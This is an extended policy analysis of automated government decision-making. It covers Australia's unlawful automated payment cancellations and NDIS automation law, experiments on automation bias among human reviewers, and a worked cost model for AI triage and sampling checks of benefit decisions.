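DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice", so it had planned no changes to the process. The policy staff who asked for the amendment assumed that the department's lawyers understood how the automated steps worked. The agencies also left their procedures almost unchanged. An officer who reconsidered a cancellation under those procedures could therefore have checked the excuse again and missed the discretion, as the first officer had.

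The law already allowed the head of DEWR to use computer programs to make social security decisions, and treated those decisions as the head's own. That did not make the cancellations lawful, because nobody had considered whether to cancel.

### How the fault came to light

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. That is about eight a week nationwide, so an individual reviewer would probably have seen very few. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with about 16% of people using the employment service. At least 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. These figures would have given an auditor good reason to read the files, although they would not have revealed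 the legal error by themselves.

Quality checks at both agencies missed the fault. A check that compares a decision with the agency's own procedures can easily miss this kind of error, because the decision may follow those procedures. An official could have exposed the fault with a single test case by entering a fictional job seeker who had no excuse but whose payment should continue. The software would have cancelled the payment.

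DEWR eventually identified the problem, but the Ombudsman found a significant delay before the department's head, Natalie James, paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. Even then, another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a different section of the law. James paused those cancellations on 24 September. DEWR staff briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November, and James formally notified him on 4 December. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, also raised concerns with his office.

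The consultancy Deloitte found other problems with the software in a review completed in June 2025. Repeated changes had made it unstable, and its logic did not match the policy or the law. Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system's decisions were sound. It also compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. None of those four countries relied heavily on automation for this work, according to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*.

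The 964 people may be a small fraction of those affected by unlawful decisions. The Point (2026) reports an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres, that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024. This estimate comes from an advocacy group, is not an official finding, and covers a longer period than the figure of 964. But the Ombudsman also said that cancellations under other parts of the law might have affected more job seekers.

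### Compensation that still depended on the claimant

DEWR reviewed all the cancellations under the amended provision without waiting for people to complain, a form of bulk correction like Britain's search for underpaid pensioners. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had made 651 recommendations for immediate compensation, worth $936,124.80, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80.

The average recommended payment was about $1,438. At 2025 rates, a job seeker with a partner would lose about $1,430 in benefits over four weeks. The payments therefore seem to have roughly replaced the lost benefits, with little or nothing for late fees, damaged credit or the loss of a home. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the approach unfair because people who wanted more had to track down old records, although the agencies had caused the error. He recommended that DEWR consider financial and other losses,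 and invite and help people to describe them before deciding on compensation.

Some 313 people had no recommendation for immediate compensation, and 54 of them had sent more information for a second review. Even in this bulk correction, the outcome depended partly on who responded. Bulk correction is also harder when officials have skipped a judgement than when a program has miscalculated. DEWR could not fix the error just by rerunning corrected software, because somebody had to consider what an official would have decided about a person's circumstances two or three years earlier.

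DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). The government announced $44 million, mostly for human decision-makers who would consider people's circumstances before reducing or cancelling payments. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, told The Point that the extra staff would not help people whose payments were suspended because of a provider's decision. Providers' decisions lead to far more suspensions than cancellations, and the scheme produces around 2.7 million suspension notices a year. Even a brief suspension can cause people who live from one fortnight to the next to miss their rent.

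### Why one correction did not lead to others

Under Robodebt, a tribunal member could cancel the debt under review but could not order the department to stop averaging or to search for other debts based on it. Senior officials and ministers could stop the program, but the rulings did not oblige them to. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the head of DEWR could pause cancellations and eventually did, but the officials who handled individual cases could not reprogram the software.

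Many people never asked for a review. In the Robodebt scheme, a person might pay because an official letter said she owed money and she had thrown away her payslips. A job seeker whose payment had stopped could apply again after four weeks, which may have seemed more useful than disputing the cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found the agencies' information about reviews and complaints unclear. Automatic suspension made it even harder to challenge a penalty, because a person in the penalty zone could lose access to her payment before explaining what had happened. The Ombudsman suggested giving people five days to respond before suspending their payments.

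The two faults needed different remedies. The department behind Robodebt was warned repeatedly, so a duty either to appeal against a ruling or to apply it to similar cases could have ended income averaging in 2017. That duty would not have helped with the job seekers' cancellations unless somebody had noticed the missing discretion and won a ruling on it. For that fault, the agencies needed to test the software against the new law in April 2022.

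### Learning from tribunals

In December 2024 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2024) published advice on how agencies should learn from tribunal decisions. The four agencies his office had examined, which included Services Australia and the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), accounted for 95.8% of the tribunal's cases. He said each agency should have a strategy for tracking how many people go to the tribunal, how long cases take, how often the agency loses, settles or sees a case withdrawn, and which decisions it appeals.

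Counting settlements matters because an agency can avoid an unfavourable ruling by settling, as the department did with Masterton. A rise in settlements over one type of debt can be as informative as a series of defeats. The Ombudsman found that Comcare, the federal workers' compensation agency, already analysed its cases this way, so the practice is feasible.

He also urged agencies to use the new tribunal's powers to refer and escalate cases. The tribunal's president can send a case that raises an important issue to a special panel, whose decisions other members must take into account. If this panel had existed in 2017, it could have given an authoritative answer on averaging. But neither the panel nor the Ombudsman's statistics would reveal a fault that produced no tribunal cases.

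DEWR had useful figures much more readily available. The Ombudsman found that reviewers overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions, but that DEWR's action against providers did not seem to reflect this. In his second report on the framework, he recommended that DEWR study these reversals, tell providers about them and correct recurring problems. This resembles the American Appeals Council's practice of counting its reasons for returning cases, although the Ombudsman did not prescribe a set of codes.

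### A common framework and an auditor

The royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said people should know when an agency uses automation and how to challenge the result, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed that a new or existing body monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical design, fairness and usability.

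An auditor could find errors that people have no reason to report. The Australian National Audit Office, for example, examined the administration of the age pension. It estimated underpayments of $1.33 billion and overpayments of $3.67 billion for the three years to June 2024, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to Parliament by Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026). Software calculated the pension rates, but some of the errors may have come from incorrect information about pensioners.

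Work on the framework has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on it around the end of 2024, but Brennan and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney wrote in May 2026 that the department had published no recommendations. They counted 46 legal provisions that, as of 2024, let computers make decisions under particular Acts. The safeguards were inconsistent, and in many cases there were none. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has since made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it.

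Agencies also disclose little about their programs. The federal information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four said they did so, and none published a policy on how they used automation.

The slow progress has disadvantaged job seekers. The 2022 law that introduced the discretion over cancellations also required DEWR's head to establish a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted one, then postponed it after the royal commission to keep it consistent with the government-wide rules. More than three years after Parliament required the framework, it was still not in place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have adopted the protections and revised them later.

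### Letting a computer exercise judgement

While this framework was still being prepared, Parliament passed a law allowing much broader automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Both houses had passed the bill by 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force. Under the bill as introduced, the automation provisions were due to begin on the seventh day after it was signed, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

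The bill let the head of the NDIA arrange for computer programs to make "evaluative determinations". These include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a person meets a condition. The bill covered administrative action for preparing people's support plans, for NDIS payments and for any other area the minister specified.

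In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised explanatory memorandum* (2026), the government argues for the wider law on the grounds that the scheme has grown faster than anyone expected when Parliament created it in 2013, and that this growth threatens its future. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the May budget forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years. That figure covers all the proposed cuts, so it does not show how much automation would save.

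The government promises that automation will make services efficient and timely. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives the example of processing claims and payments, with suitable oversight. Few people would object to a program that pays valid invoices faster. But applying a simple payment rule does not require a power to exercise discretion, so the example supports only part of what the bill allowed.

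Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly let computers make discretionary decisions. They wanted a general ban, with an exception where automation would clearly benefit the person affected, similar to Canada's rule that software may approve but not refuse. They also objected that the minister could extend automation through secondary legislation, and warned of hidden limits on internal and external review. In *Robodebt encore?*, Weisenberger (2026) goes further and writes that the law removes the right of appeal. Brennan and colleagues' submission supports the narrower criticism that some automated decisions could be harder to review than the same decisions made by a person.

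Anderson (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, gave the bill a more balanced assessment. The Ombudsman welcomed its safeguards for automated decisions. The minister had to be satisfied that automation was appropriate, and the head of the NDIA had to set out a standard procedure and consider whether using the computer program was lawful. The head could also replace an automated decision that was not "correct or preferable". But Anderson warned that these requirements could not guarantee fair decisions in practice, and that the power to correct mistakes did not excuse the agency from using lawful programs in the first place.

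The power to replace a decision addresses the main weakness of the aged care tool, which is that staff cannot override its results. However, Anderson describes it as a power for the head of the agency to use personally, and Brennan and colleagues wanted other officers to have it too. If a program made 100,000 decisions and 1% were wrong, someone would have to find the 1,000 errors and the agency head would have to replace each decision. Brennan and colleagues also asked for duties to test the programs, tell people about errors and allow outside oversight.

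In July the government amended the bill to require the NDIA to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they begin. This gives experts a chance to spot an obvious fault, but a week is a short time to do it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), which summarises the Senate's amendments, lists no further changes to the automation provisions.

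One of those amendments does address a problem also seen in Robodebt. Under the bill, a person who failed to keep the required records of NDIS spending could have to repay the money. Anderson called this potentially "a very blunt instrument", since it could punish an honest mistake. The Senate's changes require the NDIA to tell a participant why it believes there is a debt, allow 28 days for a reply and explain any decision to recover the money. Participants can also offer other evidence that they received the service. Similar rules would have helped the woman with no payslips only if an official had accepted that an average was not proof.

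It is not yet clear how far the NDIA will use its new power. In December 2025, after The Guardian reported on an internal briefing suggesting that staff would be unable to amend computer-generated plans, the agency promised that "real people" would always approve them. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* noted that the agency did not elaborate. The promise would mean little if those people could approve a plan but not change it. An independent review in 2029 must examine how the new law affects rights to review and appeal.

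## Experiments on people who check a machine's decisions

Many administrations rely on an official to catch a program's mistakes. That official must notice that a result is wrong and have the power to reject it, a power that the people who approve Australian aged care assessments lack. Researchers have tested whether people notice such mistakes, with participants including child-welfare staff, bankers and members of the public. Most of these studies concern people who check each output as it arrives, not reviewers who hear an objection from the person affected.

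### Recent studies of AI-assisted review

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can give the other side a default judgment. Nobody disputes the claim, so the outcome depends heavily on whoever checks the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked such cases with and without an AI assistant. Across 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and cut the time they spent on each legal requirement by more than 25%.

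This is encouraging, but an average gain doesn't show whether people caught the assistant's mistakes, because people who simply copied an accurate assistant would also have improved.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) looked separately at cases in which the AI was wrong. Participants had to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content under the EU's Digital Services Act. One group saw a conventional explanation of the AI's answer. The other used "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the choice to the person. When the AI was wrong, the second group's rate of correct choices was 28 percentage points higher.

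The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Sweden's employment service similarly requires extra work from officials who depart from its system's recommendation.

An agency can also have the machine check the official's decision. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main food benefit in the United States. A caseworker makes a preliminary decision, a language model reads the file and flags possible errors, and a human reviewer checks each flag. The simulation allows five minutes per flag. No real reviewers took part, so the simulation can't show how often people would dismiss a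 correct flag.

However, the simulated reviewers finish one category of error before they start the next. In a real office, the same person would then see similar mistakes and might notice a common cause.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial of chatbots with real caseworkers. The chatbots helped the caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbots were accurate.

### From cockpits to courtrooms

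Early research on automation bias was mostly about pilots and others who monitored conventional automated systems. It identified two kinds of mistake. People overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it, or they follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. A benefits officer makes the first kind of mistake by paying a false claim that the software did not flag, and the second by refusing a valid claim because the software rejected it.

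*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews this research and later work on public services. Training reduced people's bias toward deferring to a program but did not remove it. London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges have tended to err in the other direction, often overriding a risk assessment's recommendation to release a defendant. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

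### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence from a working public service comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records from welfare, criminal justice and health services. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved.

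A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so screeners saw some scores that were too low or too high, usually by a small amount. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used records of 11,802 calls to compare the scores screeners saw with those the model should have produced.

When a case had a mandatory label, screeners sent it for investigation 66% of the time. This fell to 57% when the label was wrong, so they were evidently using other information. They still followed the wrong label more often than not, though some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, because a child with a lower score can still be in danger.

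The screeners dealt better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. Social workers then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, but in only 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had recognised a real risk. For scores that were too high, there was a similarly clear pattern only in the top band.

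De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners heard the calls, could open the original records and had made these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The study was retrospective, so it could not separate these influences. It also used the model's corrected score as the standard, and that score can be wrong about a family.

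The screeners corrected many individual cases but apparently did not discover the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have found it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. A screener who saw "previous reports: 0" next to a family's long history would have known that the data were wrong, not just that the score looked odd. But the display might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

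### Dutch school boards and civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people trust advice more when it comes from a machine. Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board choosing which of three teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. The researchers told all participants that the score was 95% accurate, but told some that an algorithm had produced it and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

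| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. None of the three studies found automation bias.

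The second and third studies also tested whether people follow advice selectively when it fits a stereotype. The researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan surname in some versions and a Dutch one in others. Citizens of Dutch descent dismissed her in 12.3% of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak, since the difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. The effect was no stronger when the score came from an algorithm.

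Civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the teacher in 5.0% of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had the Dutch one. They took part just after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk and had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. The government had resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made officials more alert to discrimination. The result is therefore weak evidence of how officials behave in ordinary times.

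The experiment compared a machine with a human expert, which is a narrower question than whether a busy official approves too many of a program's results. Participants made one hypothetical decision, with the contrary evidence right next to the score. The decision had no correct answer, so rejecting a score that was supposedly 95% accurate may not have been wise.

### Professionals and a discriminatory adviser

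The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

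About a third of the professionals worked alone. The others received grades either from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account or from a "fair" one that did not. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Those who worked without an AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, while those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, favoured men too. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

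The professionals often went against both AIs. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The grades' modest influence still changed which gender they favoured overall. They also overrode the AI badly, since most would have earned more by always following its grades. Those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment was an online game with small payments, in which participants knew only six facts about each applicant. Unlike the Allegheny screeners, they could not look up the original records. That may be why they corrected so little, although the studies differed in many other ways.

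The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to distrust a program that kept giving bad advice, even after they had received an explanation of the algorithm and worked with it repeatedly. This suggests that a reviewer can see many examples of a systematic error without recognising it.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

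Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. By his classification, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that such policies can make matters worse.

Green first argues that governments accept a risky algorithm because a person will oversee it. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about a program that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green finds this reasoning circular because if the score must not change the sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change the sentence, the court's doubts about its quality still apply.

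He then argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers, and training does not fully solve the problem. Checking a prediction may be harder than making one, particularly if the agency bought the program because it predicts better than the agency's staff do.

The third premise is that an oversight rule reassures the public and shifts the blame, whether or not it works. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the officers who had used the system. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that oversight rules legitimise faulty systems and protect the leaders who chose them.

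He proposes that agencies justify high-stakes systems in public reports before using them, not that they let algorithms run without people. Each report would explain why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the algorithm is accurate and fair. An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would have to show that it worked, through experiments first with members of the public and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would continue to monitor how staff used the system. Walter (2023) made a similar proposal for the EU's AI Act, under which nobody should rely on human oversight that fails its tests.

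Under Green's proposal, an algorithm could make a decision mostly or entirely alone if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. He thinks too much human involvement in such cases might make the results worse.

Defenders of oversight can answer that his second premise is too broad. The Allegheny screeners corrected some errors, and the Dutch participants did not defer to the algorithm. An agency might be able to reproduce the conditions that helped, such as access to the original records. *Better Together* adds that oversight serves accountability and empathy. A person who has lost a benefit may need an official to listen and take responsibility, even if the official is no more accurate than the program.

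They can also object that Green demands more proof that oversight of machines works than agencies have for their existing checks on people. The American Board of Veterans' Appeals, for example, reviewed its judges' drafts for years without measurable benefit.

These replies show that oversight can be useful, but they don't show that a particular agency's oversight works. An agency that cites Allegheny as evidence should have to show that its own staff have similar information, time and experience. Green therefore seems right to demand a test before launch, at least for high-stakes systems. An agency could run one fairly cheaply by slipping files with known errors into an official's ordinary work and counting how many the official catches. This would also test Vos's prediction that judges who receive too many machine decisions will simply approve them.

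### When the person affected objects

Green also criticises reconsideration after the decision. He argues that many people don't know how to ask for it, and that the decision may already have harmed them by the time they receive an answer. The low rates of challenge in Britain and Australia support him. He also predicts that the human reviewer will seldom improve the decision, but he bases this on studies of people who were deciding whether to follow a prediction. He does not cite experiments in which the person affected had explained what was wrong.

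Reviewing only the decisions people object to can reduce mistakes even when reviewing every decision would increase them. Suppose a program decides 1,000 files and gets 50 wrong. An official who decides every file again, and is right 90% of the time, will make 100 mistakes. Now suppose that only 30 people object, and that nine of them received wrong decisions. If the same official decides those 30 files again with the same accuracy, about three will be wrong instead of nine, which lowers the total from 50 mistakes to about 44.

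The example assumes that people who receive wrong decisions are more likely to object, and that disputed files are no harder than the rest. It also assumes that the official ignores the program's answer. An official who used it sensibly could do better, but even then, 41 mistakes would remain in files that nobody disputed.

None of these experiments gave reviewers the affected person's objection to a machine's decision, so none tested reconsideration directly. The Dutch studies come closest, because participants saw a written evaluation that contradicted the score. About nine in ten did not follow the score. An applicant's bank statement or doctor's letter might have a similar effect on a reviewer. But the Dutch evaluation came from a personnel officer, and reviewers may give less weight to an applicant's own account.

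The evidence is also indirect on whether reviewers do better if they can't see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) and Green both cite research in which people relied less on an AI, or worked better with it, when they made their own decision before seeing its recommendation. However, those people did eventually see the recommendation.

Two of the experiments included people who worked without any AI, with mixed results. People who checked default judgments were less accurate without the assistant. The professionals in Italy and Germany who worked alone did not share the generic AI's preference for men, but they favored women.

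A sensible compromise would be for the reviewer to read the objection and the evidence and record a decision before seeing the program's answer. The reviewer could still correct their own oversights afterward, and the agency would have a record of every disagreement.

An agency could test this with real disputes by randomly assigning reviewers to see the program's answer at the start, after recording their own decision, or not at all. An independent panel could also decide a sample of the same files. To measure the effect of the objection, the agency could withhold it from additional reviewers whose decisions would not count.

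### What affected people want

In the master's thesis *Legit or Not?*, Sanchez Velez (2025) asked 164 people about hypothetical decisions by Dutch local government. They considered automated decisions less legitimate when the task was complex and when there was no human oversight. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people may accept a machine for a simple request and still want a person for a complicated one.

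Opinion also depends on who would bear the consequences. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) reports research by the institute and the Toulouse School of Economics, which found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical about AI in welfare decisions. An agency that surveys only the general public could therefore overestimate how willing its claimants are to accept an AI program.

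Such surveys measure people's confidence in a procedure, not whether it corrects mistakes. A claimant may feel reassured that an official has checked her file without knowing that the official spent ten seconds on it. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), reports doubts about how much people contribute to decisions that authorities describe as only "partially automated". Some complaints it received, especially about Affelnet, an online system that allocates school places, pointed to problems that might affect many pupils.

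## A worked design for AI triage of low-stakes decisions

Triage, reconsideration, random checks and bulk correction deal with different errors, so an office that lets a program decide cases needs all of them. An imaginary example, with invented figures, shows how they fit together and what they cost. A city council pays a £40 heating grant to residents on low incomes and receives 100,000 applications a year. An AI program reads each application and its documents, proposes an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. Having an officer review a file costs £3.

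The grant is low-stakes for most applicants because the council can pay it late without much harm, but the stakes are higher for someone whose prepayment meter runs out in January.

### When to send a file to an officer

Let *p* be the chance that the program's answer is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a review. The office should send a file to an officer when *p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*L*. With a loss of £40 and a review cost of £3, the threshold is 7.5%. A file with a 10% chance of error has an expected loss of £4, which is more than the cost of a review, so it should go to an officer. At 5% the expected loss is only £2, so the program can decide.

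The rule assumes officers are always right. If they get 2% of files wrong, a review removes only part of the risk and the threshold rises to 9.5%. The rule also treats every loss as £40, although a pensioner who turns off her heating after a wrongful refusal loses more. If the council values her loss at £100, the threshold for refusing her falls to 3%. The council could reasonably set a lower threshold for refusals than for approvals.

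Suppose the rule sends 10,000 files to officers and the program decides the other 90,000, approving 72,000 and refusing 18,000. The reviews cost £30,000 a year, compared with £300,000 if officers read every file.

The saving is real only if the program's estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of its answers are wrong among the files where it estimates a 5% chance of error. Suppose it estimates 2% for a group of files in which 30% of its answers are wrong. The rule sends none of these files to an officer because the expected loss appears to be 80p a file, when it is really £12.

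Language models can often be confidently wrong. One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the largest model usually gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller model was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Sending questions from cheaper models to more expensive ones when the cheaper models' confidence seemed low achieved at most 36% accuracy, while using the mid-sized model for every question achieved 40%.

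Heating applications are much easier than graduate science, and GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the council should not expect a 48% error rate. But in a small follow-up with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of the consistent answers were still wrong.

Ding also changed the order of the multiple-choice options. GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of 48 questions. The council could run a similar test by shuffling the pages of an application, and send the file to an officer if the result changed. This would catch some cases of false confidence, but not those where the program misreads a document the same way every time.

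### One misread letter

Suppose a housing association redesigns the letter its tenants use to prove their low income. The new version prints the date of issue where the old one printed the expiry date. The program classifies every new letter as expired and estimates only a 1% chance that it is wrong. Over a year, it refuses 900 tenants who should have received the grant.

Each wrongly refused tenant can ask an officer to consider the application afresh. If 5% ask and officers correct 80% of those refusals, reconsideration corrects 4% of all wrongful refusals (0.05 × 0.80). Here, 45 tenants ask and 36 of them receive the grant. The remaining 864, made up of 855 who never asked and nine whose refusals an officer confirmed, lose £34,560 in total.

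Better reviewers would hardly change this, because even perfect ones would leave 855 refusals uncorrected. If 20% of the tenants asked for a review, reviewers would correct 144 refusals and leave 756. Persuading more tenants to ask would help more than training reviewers, but most of the refusals would remain.

The wording of the refusal could affect how many people ask for a review. A popular form of explanation, the counterfactual, describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "you would have qualified if your income were £500 lower". Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a woman who is refused a mortgage because the bank's records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but many others would be equally true, and nothing ensures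 that she receives the useful one. They conclude that the bank should simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

For the council, this would mean writing "your letter expired on 1 October" and enclosing a copy of the letter. A tenant could see the mistake in seconds. Huang and Grote argue from imagined cases, so they can't say how many more people would object. They also suggest letting people test several counterfactuals with a caseworker's help, which would be hard to justify for a £40 grant.

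Better notices would not reveal wrongful approvals, because nobody disputes them. An office that adjusts its program only to reduce reversals will tend to make it approve more people, whether or not they qualify.

### Errors that arrive together

Shared causes also make the number of errors much less predictable. Suppose a program decides *N* cases and gets each one wrong with probability *p*. On average it makes *Np* errors. If the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the variance of the number of errors is

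*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

Each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. Each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of decisions adds *rp*(1 − *p*), because an error in one file makes an error in the other more likely.

If each of 10,000 decisions has a 5% chance of error, the average number of errors is 500, whatever the correlation between errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 22, so the total will usually be between 456 and 544. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 690, which is larger than the average.

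A standard deviation that large means the errors come in bursts. For example, nine batches in ten might contain about 270 errors each and the tenth about 2,570. The average is still 500, and the council could truthfully report 95% accuracy over the long run. But in the bad batch, more than a quarter of the decisions would be wrong.

At a correlation of 0.1, a pre-launch test on 10,000 files provides about as much information about the long-run error rate as ten independent decisions, because the term in square brackets is about 1,000. The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of files, but real errors cluster around particular documents or rules. The council should therefore test many kinds of document from different months, not just a large number of recent files.

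### How many files to check

The council needs to check decisions that nobody has challenged. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues recommend regularly setting aside a random sample of AI outputs for people to analyse, which they call "human alongside the loop". This review also keeps officers in practice at deciding cases themselves.

The misread letters affect 1% of the program's 90,000 decisions. The chance that a random sample of *n* decisions misses all of them is 0.99 to the power *n*. With 299 decisions, that chance falls just below 5%, so the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected file. But one wrong refusal could easily look like an error specific to that case. To have a 95% chance of finding at least three, which would suggest a common cause, the council needs about 630 decisions.

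These figures hold only if officers recognise every mistake in the sample. If they notice only 80%, the council needs to check 373 decisions instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one. Officers should therefore read the original letter and record their own answers before seeing the program's.

Sampling by document type can find the same fault with fewer files. Suppose the council recognises 30 types and checks ten decisions of each, or 300 in total. If the redesigned letter counts as a separate type, all ten refusals checked for that type will be wrong. If the council's system groups it with 18,000 similar letters, the ten files have only a 40% chance of including at least one affected tenant.

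| Method | Files to check | Result for the misread letters |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 299 | 95% chance of at least one |
| Random sample | 630 | 95% chance of at least three |
| Ten files for each of 30 document types | 300 | Ten, if the new letter is a separate type |
| Coding reversals by cause | Only disputed files | 36 over the year, if 5% of tenants ask |

The advantage of sampling by type is greater for rare faults. If only 90 people had the new letter, a random sample would need 2,995 decisions for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the council can sample by type only if it knows which types matter, so it should keep a random sample as well. When it estimates the overall error rate, it must weight each type by its share of all decisions, or rare types will count too heavily.

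Officers already read the disputed files, so coding reversals by cause, as the American Appeals Council did with its remands, adds little work. An officer who corrects a refusal would select "date misread" and the type of letter from a list. Three such corrections would probably accumulate in about a month, plus the time taken to answer the requests.

Requests can also reveal a pattern before officers have answered them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential statistical test that compares a group's share of complaints with its share of everyone the system affects. An office can repeat the test as each complaint arrives while still limiting the risk of a false alarm. In historical data on mortgages and vaccine side effects, the test needed only a fraction of the reports to identify groups already known to have suffered more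 harm.

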